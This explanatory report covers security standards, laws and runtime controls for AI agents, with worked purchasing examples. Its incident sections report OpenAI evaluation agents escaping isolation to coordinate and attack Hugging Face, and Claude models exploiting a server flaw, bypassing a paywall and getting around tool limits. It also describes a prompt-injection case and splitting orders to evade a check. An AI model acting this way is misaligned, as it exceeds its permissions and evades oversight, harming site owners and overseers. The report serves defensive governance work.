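| October | NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) | Voluntary practices |
| November | NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) | Announcement of a workshop report |
| November | Classification of attacks on agents and defences against them | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

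The last of these, which NIST (2026) announced on 9 November, could give standards bodies a common vocabulary for attacks, but it does not specify which defences a vendor should install.

### Security controls for agents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as keeping logs and limiting access. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes planned overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

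A January outline for systems that make predictions shows what an entry would look like. In its entry for the "least privilege" control, an organisation is to give users, services and models only the access they need. An agent overlay could go further and have the accounting firm limit its bookkeeping agent to one client's account per task.

That overlay probably won't be published soon. NIST (2026) put the agent volume last in its planned release order and expected to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. It had hoped to publish the first two drafts by mid-2026, but on 20 October the project page still had only the January outline for download. Starting with simpler systems is a reasonable way to work out the method, but it leaves companies that already use agents without specific guidance.

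The finished overlays will also be optional. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as suit them.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

In spring 2026 six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It divides the risks of agentic AI into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

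| Category | Scenario | Relevant advice |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments | Give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, which lets an attacker reach billing and refunds | Check permissions for each action and keep agents apart |
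| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | State what the agent must not do and require approval for important decisions |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth, accept one another's invented results and choose a malicious tool | Restrict agents to approved tools and contain failures |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Keep unified logs that agents cannot alter |

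The accountability scenario resembles Maria's overpayment. The museum, the accounting firm and the bank would each have part of the record, and somebody would have to combine those parts to find the assistant's mistake.

The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation could instead simplify it or stop doing it. A hospital following this advice might let an agent sort supply requests but not change prescriptions.

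Agents are already used in ways that go beyond that advice, and the guidance itself says they increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It recommends introducing agents in phases and giving them more autonomy as people learn the agents' limits, but it leaves each organisation to judge when a task is no longer low-risk.

Some recommendations are stricter than the protocols. The agencies recommend that every agent have a cryptographic identity and that systems refuse any agent not on a trusted register. A2A makes signed Agent Cards optional and requires no register. The pharmacy chain could follow this advice, but its purchasing agent could then no longer hire a haulier it had just found.

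The Australian Signals Directorate guidance refers readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for lists of threats and describes the relevant standards as immature. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations on 1 May to "read and implement" the guidance. Neither the guidance nor the NSA's sheet on MCP, which followed later that month, sets penalties for companies that ignore it.

### What companies and institutes told NIST

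NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) opened a consultation that ran from January to 9 March. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters thought that established security practices still applied but needed adapting.

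They agreed more on prompt injection than on any other threat. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, companies including Perplexity and CrowdStrike argued that a model's own resistance to it was not enough and that agents need at least one fixed check outside the model.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, the response from the Center for a New American Security (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), supports this view with a study in which attackers who adjusted their attempts after each failure achieved success rates above 90% against 12 defences. The defences' developers had reported rates near zero, but they had tested against attacks that did not adapt.

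Commenters agreed much less about the remedies.

**Identity.** Okta, which sells login software, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an agent naming service based on domains. Each proposal would suit its author's business. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses could become the default that every other firm has to build on. They see little danger for now of one company dictating the whole framework, because the commenters work on many different parts of the agent market.

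Hayum, Egan and Withers objected that A2A secures the connection between agents but verifies nothing about the agents themselves. Signed cards only partly address this problem, because they can identify an agent's publisher but not its model or design.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for running agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers on one computer share the kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent escape. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which separates agents more strongly but usually takes more memory. The extra memory matters more to a small developer than to a cloud company.

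Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that does not prescribe particular methods. Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, and contrasted this with what today's agents achieve. Over 100,000 tasks, an agent would fail at about 100 at the lower level and about one at the higher. A numerical target would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, but regulators would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

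Several companies wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint.

**Records.** Many business customers want AI providers to store none of their data, and providers advertise this option. Hayum and colleagues want guidelines for companies to keep some records of agent activity for a minimum period, such as 30 days, so that investigators can study incidents. They would limit these records to what the agent did and restrict who may see them. In Maria's case, such a record might show when the bookkeeping agent called the payment tool but not which invoice the assistant had read.

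### Laws that already reach agents

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, the US Federal Trade Commission Act and California's SB 53 do not mention MCP, A2A or the OWASP lists. The EU adopted its two acts before Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. The laws set duties in general terms, and vendors have to work out how those duties apply to a tool call.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
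|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of AI in listed sensitive areas | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, secure the system | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected products, including software | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents; build secure products from December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
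| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses, but not banks | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 for each violation of it |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish safety information, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
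| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For large companies, the EU limits are whichever of the two amounts is higher.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates most systems according to their use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses someone's creditworthiness is normally classed as high-risk. An agent that books lorries or pays a museum's invoices normally is not, even though a mistake could cost more than mishandling a job application.

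Providers of high-risk systems must design them to record events automatically and let a person intervene or stop them. Providers must also protect the systems against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model err, which could cover prompt injection. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and normally keep the logs for at least six months. MCP only recommends that clients log tool use, so a recruitment agent could comply with the protocol without meeting the legal requirements for logging.

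These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

General-purpose agents make it harder to tell who is responsible. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the museum bought an ordinary office assistant and set it up to rank job applicants, the museum could become the provider and have far more obligations than it expected.

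Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose tools or services form part of the system. The agreement must set out the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. It would therefore be difficult for the provider to let its agent connect to a newly discovered MCP server. The rule exempts suppliers that publish their tools under an open-source licence, and many MCP servers are published this way.

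### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU if it connects to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw in its product has to act in three steps:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning to the designated national security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
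2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy, it sends a final report.

Severe security incidents follow the same first two deadlines, with a final report about a month after the second notification.

These duties apply to products already on the market. If an attacker used a flaw in a desktop assistant to read the museum's files, the assistant's manufacturer would have to report it. The manufacturer would not have to report a flaw that a researcher found if there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. It would not have to report Maria's overpayment either, because nobody attacked the product and its security did not fail.

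The law covers the servers behind a product if the manufacturer is responsible for them and the product needs them to work. It generally does not cover a service that runs entirely online and is not part of a product. It would therefore probably cover the museum's desktop assistant but might not cover the bank's payment server.

Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, probably including the Linux Foundation, have lighter duties and face no fines. But a company that builds a paid product with an official MCP kit must check the kit's security, and is responsible for its own product even if the flaw is in the kit.

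From 11 December 2027, products must also meet general security requirements. These include protection against unauthorised access and a record of security-related activity, where relevant under the manufacturer's risk assessment. A company selling MCP software in the EU may therefore have to treat some of the protocol's SHOULD rules, such as those on authentication and logging, as mandatory.

### US consumer protection law

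The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A company could violate the ban on deception by advertising that its agent asks for approval before every payment when it does not. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the FTC could apply this test to poor computer security. Hackers had broken into the hotel group's systems three times and stolen customers' payment details. The FTC could use the same reasoning against a company whose agent exposed customer records through an MCP server that required no login.

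This law already applies to agents, even if legislators never define the term. Its weakness is that a vendor may learn what counts as adequate security only after something has gone wrong. For a first violation, the FTC usually seeks an order to change the practice, and it can demand large penalties only if the company breaks that order. The FTC has no authority over banks, so banking regulators oversee the museum's bank instead.

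### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Their laws would not cover the accounting firm, even if its bookkeeping agent used one of those models.

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so an agent emptying the museum's account would not qualify unless it was part of a much more serious incident.

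New York's law also applies to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for them.

Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They could reveal weak safety practices at the company that supplies a model, but they are unlikely to examine how an accountant has connected that model to a bank.

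### How voluntary standards gain legal force

Congress or the EU could write a standard into law, but a voluntary standard can also become binding in less direct ways.

A company that falsely claims to follow a standard can break consumer law, even if the standard is voluntary. The FTC took action against some companies that falsely said they had joined Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. It could treat a false claim of MCP conformance similarly if customers relied on it.

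US federal agencies must already choose their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53. If NIST finishes its agent overlay, an agency buying an agent could require vendors to comply with it to win the contract. NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI before agencies buy it. A vendor would probably build one product for all its customers, so private buyers could benefit from the same safeguards.

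The European Commission can ask the official European standards bodies to write a technical standard for an EU law, known as a **harmonised standard**. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. This is called the "presumption of conformity". A vendor may use another method but has to show that it satisfies those requirements.

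Both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act use this system. Conforming to MCP or A2A gives no such presumption, because neither protocol is a harmonised standard. European standards bodies could borrow rules from the protocols, but would need to make many optional safeguards stricter before the result could satisfy either law.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks, but it does not specify which ones. A Texas law in force since January 2026 names NIST's risk profile for generative AI. The law can protect a company from liability if the company finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows that profile or another recognised framework.

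Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for that care. The museum could, for example, cite the six agencies' advice on limiting permissions and ask why the accounting firm's agent could reach all forty clients' accounts.

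Following a standard would help the firm but might not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly find that a vendor should have required a login on a payment server even though MCP only recommends one.

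### California's case against OpenAI

A current lawsuit may show what courts expect of companies that run agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

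California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation, and a settlement could leave it unresolved.

Published guidance could matter if the court has to judge what precautions were reasonable in July. The six agencies had recommended using sandboxes and isolating high-risk agents about two months earlier, so California could argue that OpenAI had notice of those precautions. OpenAI could answer that the guidance was voluntary and did not specify how to contain more than a thousand agents during a test. The more detailed practices from NIST, NSA and CISA appeared only in October, so they are weak evidence of what a developer should have done in July.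 Proving that the agents' software conformed to MCP or A2A would probably help neither side, because those protocols do not govern what agents do through other channels.

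## Why no protocol or catalogue decides whether an action should go ahead

A company can use MCP, A2A and the vulnerability catalogues and still have nothing that decides whether an agent's next action makes sense. The protocols check parts of each request while the agent is working, and the catalogues list ways the agent could go wrong. Courts and regulators judge the agent's actions afterwards.

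### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose Priya, who manages a veterinary clinic, tells the clinic's agent to order a three-month supply of surgical gloves as cheaply as it can.

The assistant calls a tool on the clinic's stock server over MCP and learns that the clinic used 60 boxes last month. It multiplies by three and decides to order 180. But the clinic spent last month neutering stray cats for a charity. It normally uses 20 boxes a month, so 60 would have been enough.

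The assistant then uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent for a quote. The supplier's agent pauses the task and asks what the clinic pays now. The assistant looks up the price on the stock server, answers €8.20 a box, and gets a quote of €8. The supplier might have quoted less if it had not known the current price.

Finally, the assistant calls a payment tool over MCP. The total is €1,440, just below the €1,500 at which the clinic requires Priya's approval. The clinic now has enough gloves for nine months and has spent €960 more than it needed to.

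| Step | Standard that applies | What somebody checks | What nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's request | MCP's consent principles, which are not formal requirements | The application logs Priya in | Whether the assistant understood her |
| Stock queries | MCP | The token and the inputs | Whether last month was typical |
| Supplier's quote | A2A | Whether the assistant may ask for quotes | Whether the clinic wanted to share its current price, and whether the gloves are as described |
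| Payment | MCP, plus the clinic's own limit | The token, the inputs and the amount | Whether the clinic needs 180 boxes |

The table assumes that both MCP servers require a login, which the protocol leaves optional.

The most expensive mistake happened inside the model, between two tool calls, when the assistant treated an unusual month as a normal one. The server had correctly reported last month's usage, and the supplier received a valid request for 180 boxes, so neither could detect the mistake. A delegation token would have failed here, as it did for Maria, because its cap would probably have been based on the same wrong estimate.

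The assistant revealed the clinic's current price in a message, but it had permission to read that price and to negotiate with the supplier, and its answer was a valid reply to a reasonable question.

The catalogues can help the clinic choose and configure its software before the purchase, but they play no part in the purchase itself. For example, OWASP warns about believable errors, but the clinic can't use that warning to identify which of today's payments is based on one.

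### Why requests cannot be judged one at a time

The payment server receives a payee and an amount, but whether the payment makes sense depends on the stock queries and the negotiation before it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call this sequence of steps the agent's execution path. Each step has a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model or a tool, or a delegation to another agent, which then follows its own path.

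They argue that many violations are properties of the path and do not appear in any single step. They therefore propose that a company check each action before it runs, using policies of this form:

```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

Here π_j is one of the company's policies. Its output is the probability that the proposed action would violate that policy.

| Input | Definition | Just before Priya's payment |
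|---|---|---|
| `A` | The agent's identity, with what the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner and tools | The clinic's assistant, registered for buying supplies |
| `P_i` | The partial path, meaning every step the agent has completed so far | The stock queries and the exchange with the supplier |
| `s*` | The proposed next action, with its type and input but no output, because it has not happened yet | A payment of €1,440 to the supplier |
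| `Σ` | The shared governance state, meaning relevant facts about all the organisation's agents that this agent's path does not contain | The reception desk's agent ordered gloves yesterday |

The policy must always produce the same output from the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation and find out why a payment went through. A language model cannot serve as the policy because its answers can vary. If a company wants a second model's opinion, the framework treats that as another step in the path.

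Ordinary access control is a special case of the formula that usually considers only the agent and the type of action. The score is 0 if the action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it isn't. The clinic's assistant may make payments, so every payment scores 0. A spending limit also considers the amount. Instructions in a prompt do not fit the formula, because they make a bad action less likely without checking it.

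Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several policies into the probability that the action violates at least one:

combined score = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

If three policies return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Several mild concerns can therefore block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula treats the policies as independent, so if two scores are based on the same fact, it counts that fact twice.

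The paper contains no experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, whose product is the example implementation. In that product, the scores serve as measures of severity, because nobody yet has enough records of real violations to turn them into reliable probabilities.

### Reading a confidential file, then emailing outside

Suppose a company's personnel agent is allowed to read staff files and send email outside the company. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy for such cases, in which the company gives each data source a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the policy returns the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the top level of the scale. For any other action, it returns 0.

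The scale in this example runs from 0 to 5, and the salary file has a level of 4.

| Proposed action | Access control | Path policy |
|---|---|---|
| Email a job advert to a newspaper | Allowed | 0 ÷ 5 = 0 |
| Read the salary file | Allowed | 0, because nothing leaves the company |
| Email a corrected advert to the newspaper | Allowed | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

The two emails are the same kind of action, but the agent read the salary file between them. The company decides what happens at 0.8. It could allow the email, hold it for a person to review, or block it and end the task.

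In this case the policy would hold up a harmless correction, because it is based on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. A filter that searched the email for salary figures would let the correction through, but it could miss a sentence such as "she earns twice as much as her deputy".

The policy also depends on labels, since a salary file that nobody has marked as sensitive would score 0. The proposed record keeps the highest sensitivity level for each active task, so if the agent saved a summary of the salaries and emailed it during a different task the next day, the score could be 0 unless the summary had kept the file's label.

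### Ten payments of $900

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any payment above $1,000, and an agent makes ten payments of $900. A check that evaluates each payment separately allows all ten, so the agent spends $9,000 without approval.

None of the paper's example policies adds up payments, but the function allows one that does. Such a policy could add the proposed payment to those already in the path and return 1 if the total exceeds $1,000 and nobody has approved it. The first payment brings the total to $900 and goes through. The second would bring it to $1,800, so the agent has to stop and ask for approval.

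If ten agents make one payment each, no agent's own path contains an earlier payment, so only the shared state can hold the total. Checking that total still fails if all ten checks read it before any payment updates it. The shared state in Kyvvu's product can lag slightly behind events, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. Reserving the money before the next check would prevent this, but agents would sometimes have to wait for each other.

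Deciding which payments belong together is harder. Ten payments to different plumbers for separate repairs may be ordinary business, but ten payments to one dealer for one machine add up to a $9,000 purchase that nobody approved. A running total for each payee would catch that purchase, unless the dealer billed through several companies. Auditors have the same problem with employees who split invoices. An agent might also split a purchase without trying to avoid the limit, for example if the dealer's website accepts at most $900 per order.

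### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can be correct when given but wrong by the time the action takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue. The system authorised the order under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order reaches the broker, the system reduces the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which creates version 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will still submit it.

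Nobody edited a policy in this example, so a system that watched only for policy changes would miss the problem. In Shajari's design, the last check before the broker compares the two version numbers and rejects the order. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, so the results do not show how well it would work in a real market or in another field.

The check would help Priya only if somebody noticed the mistake in time. If a colleague corrected the usage figure while the payment was waiting, the system could cancel the old approval and ask again.

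### What a review of 89 sources found missing

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to use tools. It sets out seven requirements and uses them to rate ten families of security techniques. It also rates three typical set-ups, including the two in this table.

| Requirement | What it means | MCP with OAuth in one organisation | A2A between two organisations |
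|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Attribution | Every call traces back through a verified chain to a person | Partial | None |
| R2: Explicit delegation | Software can check which actions, recipients, times and purposes the person allowed | Substantial | None |
| R3: Narrowing | No agent passes on more authority than it received | None | None |
| R4: Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn by combining permitted sources | None | None |
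| R5: Time limits | Authority ends when the task ends or the user cancels it | Substantial | None |
| R6: Runtime enforcement | An independent control can refuse or change any call before it runs | Substantial | None |
| R7: Audit | Records resist tampering and link each action to a person | Partial | None |

The ratings in the A2A column are harsher than they look. The reviewers found no documented system of this kind, so they rated an invented one and gave no credit for checks that each organisation makes on its own side. MCP's "substantial" rating for runtime enforcement is generous, because it is based on token and permission checks that don't cover a call's inputs or the steps before it.

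Surapani and colleagues identify aggregation bounds and runtime enforcement as the largest gaps. Several research systems already provide runtime enforcement by checking each call before it runs, but no standard requires every agent framework to do so.

No complete method exists for aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of actions that are each allowed, and no family of techniques rated higher than "partial". For example, a person might let an assistant read their calendar and use a map. The calendar shows an appointment every Tuesday, and the map shows that the address is a cancer clinic. The person allowed access to each source but may not have wanted the assistant to learn about an illness. Software can add up ten payments, but it has no comparable unit for adding up what an assistant learns from different sources.

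The review gives a payment example similar to Priya's purchase. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and an agent is about to charge the user's card $847, under a $1,500 maximum. Existing techniques can partly establish which agent is calling and limit the amount. But the review found no standard way to represent the step from "book the cheapest flight" to a charge of exactly $847.

They also show that the result depends on where a company puts its policy enforcement point, the component that every proposed action must pass. In their example, a calendar invitation contains text instructing an assistant to email salary information to an outside address. A check at the email service finds a valid token and an outside recipient, so without more information it must either refuse all outside email or allow this one. A check in the software that runs the agent can detect that the instruction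 came from an invitation, but it can't block the email if the agent reaches the email service another way.

The reviewers chose their sources, many of them preprints, by judgement rather than through a complete systematic search. Two authors rated the techniques independently and initially disagreed on only nine of the 70 ratings. "None" means that the 89 sources contained no suitable technique, so one may exist elsewhere.

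### Would tighter access control be enough?

A security manager could reply that none of this requires new mechanisms. If the personnel agent cannot email anyone outside the organization and the purchasing agent has a fixed total budget, neither of the two example cases can happen.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives five reasons why existing policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar, are not enough. Known techniques can address some of them.

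| Tallam's objection | How far existing techniques can answer it |
|---|---|
| They judge one request at a time, not a whole plan | An administrator can forbid a harmful step but cannot stop a harmful plan before it starts |
| They assume one caller, not a chain of people and agents | A delegation token can name several parties if the service reads it |
| They cannot easily give one agent part of another's authority | Some credentials, such as macaroons, let each holder narrow them but never widen them |
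| They do not remember earlier requests | The application can keep a running total and send it with each request |
| They answer only "allow" or "deny" | The application can respond to a refusal by asking a person |

Tallam objects that sending the history with each request can cause errors and slow the system down. That is a fair concern when the history is long and complicated, but a spending total is a single number. Kaptein and colleagues similarly reduce most paths to a few values, such as the number of steps and whether a person has given approval.

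The idea of permission that depends on earlier events also predates language-model agents. Shajari credits an earlier model called Usage Control with introducing continuous checks and attributes that can change during use. A company could treat its remaining budget as such an attribute and reduce it after every payment, which would stop the ten payments of $900.

So the manager's reply works well for a simple system. For one agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, Surapani and colleagues consider identity checks and runtime enforcement essential, and delegation, narrowing, aggregation and time limits less urgent. A clinic that lets its assistant buy from three known suppliers within a monthly budget has removed most of the danger.

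The reply works less well when the agent's job requires a risky combination of tools. A personnel agent may have to read salaries and write to an outside accountant. The company could let it write only to approved addresses, such as the accountant's, but then somebody has to update the list for every new pension provider or lawyer.

Access control also needs trustworthy facts about the task. A rule could allow payments only for restocking, but if the stated purpose of each payment comes from the agent's own model, the rule relies on the component it is supposed to control. Surapani and colleagues raise this objection to attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on facts such as the user, the purpose and the time.

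A company also cannot configure its supplier's systems. The clinic can limit what its assistant reveals, but it cannot control what the supplier's agent does with the answer. Path policies have the same problem, because Kaptein and colleagues cover agents within a single organisation and leave chains between companies for later work.

Even perfect access control would not have detected that last month was unusual. If the clinic had required approval for any order more than twice the normal size, Priya would probably have noticed the 180 boxes. But somebody has to anticipate each such mistake, and with too many rules Priya would get so many requests that she might stop reading them. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm an error would do, and a surplus of gloves does much less harm than a wrong dose of anaesthetic.

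### OpenAI's agents and the unsanctioned message board

METR found roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board, including those that attacked Hugging Face in July. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working out how to get past a hacking evaluation. The attack lasted six days, and people had previously believed that only one or two agents took part.

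The exchanges average about 58 messages and files per agent. A reviewer checking one agent's record at a time might have noticed little unusual about that number, but a reviewer who could see the whole group would have had a much clearer warning. Monitoring would therefore have needed something like the shared state in Kaptein and colleagues' function.

A2A would not have helped, because its login requirements and permission checks don't apply when agents use another channel. For the same reason, A2A cannot show that two agents are not communicating.

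A path policy has a similar limit because it can judge only the actions that pass through its checks. Kaptein and colleagues state that they assume all actions do. They also assume that agents do not plan around the checks, which they considered reasonable for the agents available in March. That second assumption is harder to rely on after July, because a large group of agents had got around the isolation meant to keep them apart.

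Ordinary security measures, such as stronger barriers between the agents and the outside network, are probably the best protection against this kind of failure. This supports strict access control, but OpenAI had already intended to isolate these agents, so a company also has to test whether its barriers work and watch for signs that they have failed.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

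Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

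IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and leaving the name and contact fields empty. A public tip form normally accepts messages from anybody, so the website had no permission to check. A stricter login would have discouraged the witnesses the form was meant for. Anthropic's side lacked a check that could have stopped the model from submitting a form nobody had asked it to submit.

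Another case shows that an agent can hold a credential without having the authority to use it. Claude requested a token and used it to query a dashboard of aggregate Georgia vote counts that normally charges for its data. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that no human had authorised this and that Claude did not access or change any voter registration records. MCP's token rules would not have prevented this, because they establish that a token is valid for a server but not that anyone wanted the agent to have it. The website's owner could have prevented it with ordinary access control, by issuing tokens only to paying customers.

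The catalogues are most useful for the software flaw. If it was in a widely used product, the server's owner could have learned from a CVE entry which version to install, and that fix would have stopped both people and agents from exploiting the flaw. But a patch would not make Claude less willing to use the next flaw it found.

Claude got around the limits on the page-fetching tool by finding another way to reach what they were supposed to block. The tool's developer can close that route, but a list of forbidden requests will always miss the ones its author did not think of. A list of permitted websites would be safer but would make the tool much less useful for open-ended research.

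*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, a strict form of access control. A developer can often replace the live web with saved pages in a test, but Priya's assistant could not order gloves from saved pages.

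## Standards being drafted for control, logging and incident response

A company that wants to check an agent's actions before they happen usually has to build the check separately for each agent product it uses. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) would give these products a common place to attach the check. Its creators launched it on 27 May 2026 and had donated it to OWASP by 2 September.

### One payment under the Agent Control Standard

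ACS relies on hooks, which are points where an agent's platform pauses and describes the proposed step to a separate program called the Guardian Agent. The Guardian returns a verdict, and the platform has to carry it out. Agent Control Standard's launch announcement lists hooks for when an agent receives input, moves from planning to acting, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts a sub-agent.

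Suppose Priya's assistant runs on a platform with these hooks, and the clinic requires her approval for any order above twice the usual quantity. The clinic normally orders 60 boxes of gloves for three months, according to its purchasing records.

1. The assistant's model proposes to pay the supplier €1,440.
2. The platform holds the call and sends the Guardian the tool's name, its inputs, the agent's identity and the earlier steps.
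3. The payment contains only a payee and an amount, but the earlier steps show that it is for 180 boxes. The Guardian compares this with the limit of 120.
4. The Guardian returns "ask", and the platform shows Priya the quantity.
5. Priya remembers the stray cats and refuses. The payment server never receives the call.
6. The platform records the proposal, the verdict and Priya's answer.

The launch announcement has only three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), a post from the security company Pillar, adds "ask" and "defer".

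| Verdict | What would happen to Priya's payment |
|---|---|
| Permit | It goes ahead unchanged |
| Deny | The platform drops it |
| Modify | The platform sends a version that the Guardian has changed |
| Ask | Priya decides |
| Defer | The decision waits, for example until the stock server supplies a full year's usage |

Modifying a payment can cause new problems. If the Guardian reduced this one to €480, the price of 60 boxes, the clinic would underpay for the 180 that the supplier had agreed to deliver. The verdict is better suited to actions that do not depend on an earlier agreement, such as sending an email, where the Guardian could remove a card number.

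AOS, an OWASP specification with similar hooks, has the same three verdicts as the ACS announcement. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)*, the documentation for a small project that implements the AOS hooks, explains that an agent is told why a request was denied. This helps the agent correct an honest mistake, but it can also help it get around the rule. If the assistant learned that the limit was 120 boxes, it could order 120 and then another 60, so the Guardian would have to add the orders together.

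### Traces and inventories

ACS also standardises what a platform records. It extends OpenTelemetry, which many companies use to follow a request through their software, and OCSF, a common format for security events. A security team could therefore read an agent's records with the monitoring tools it already has.

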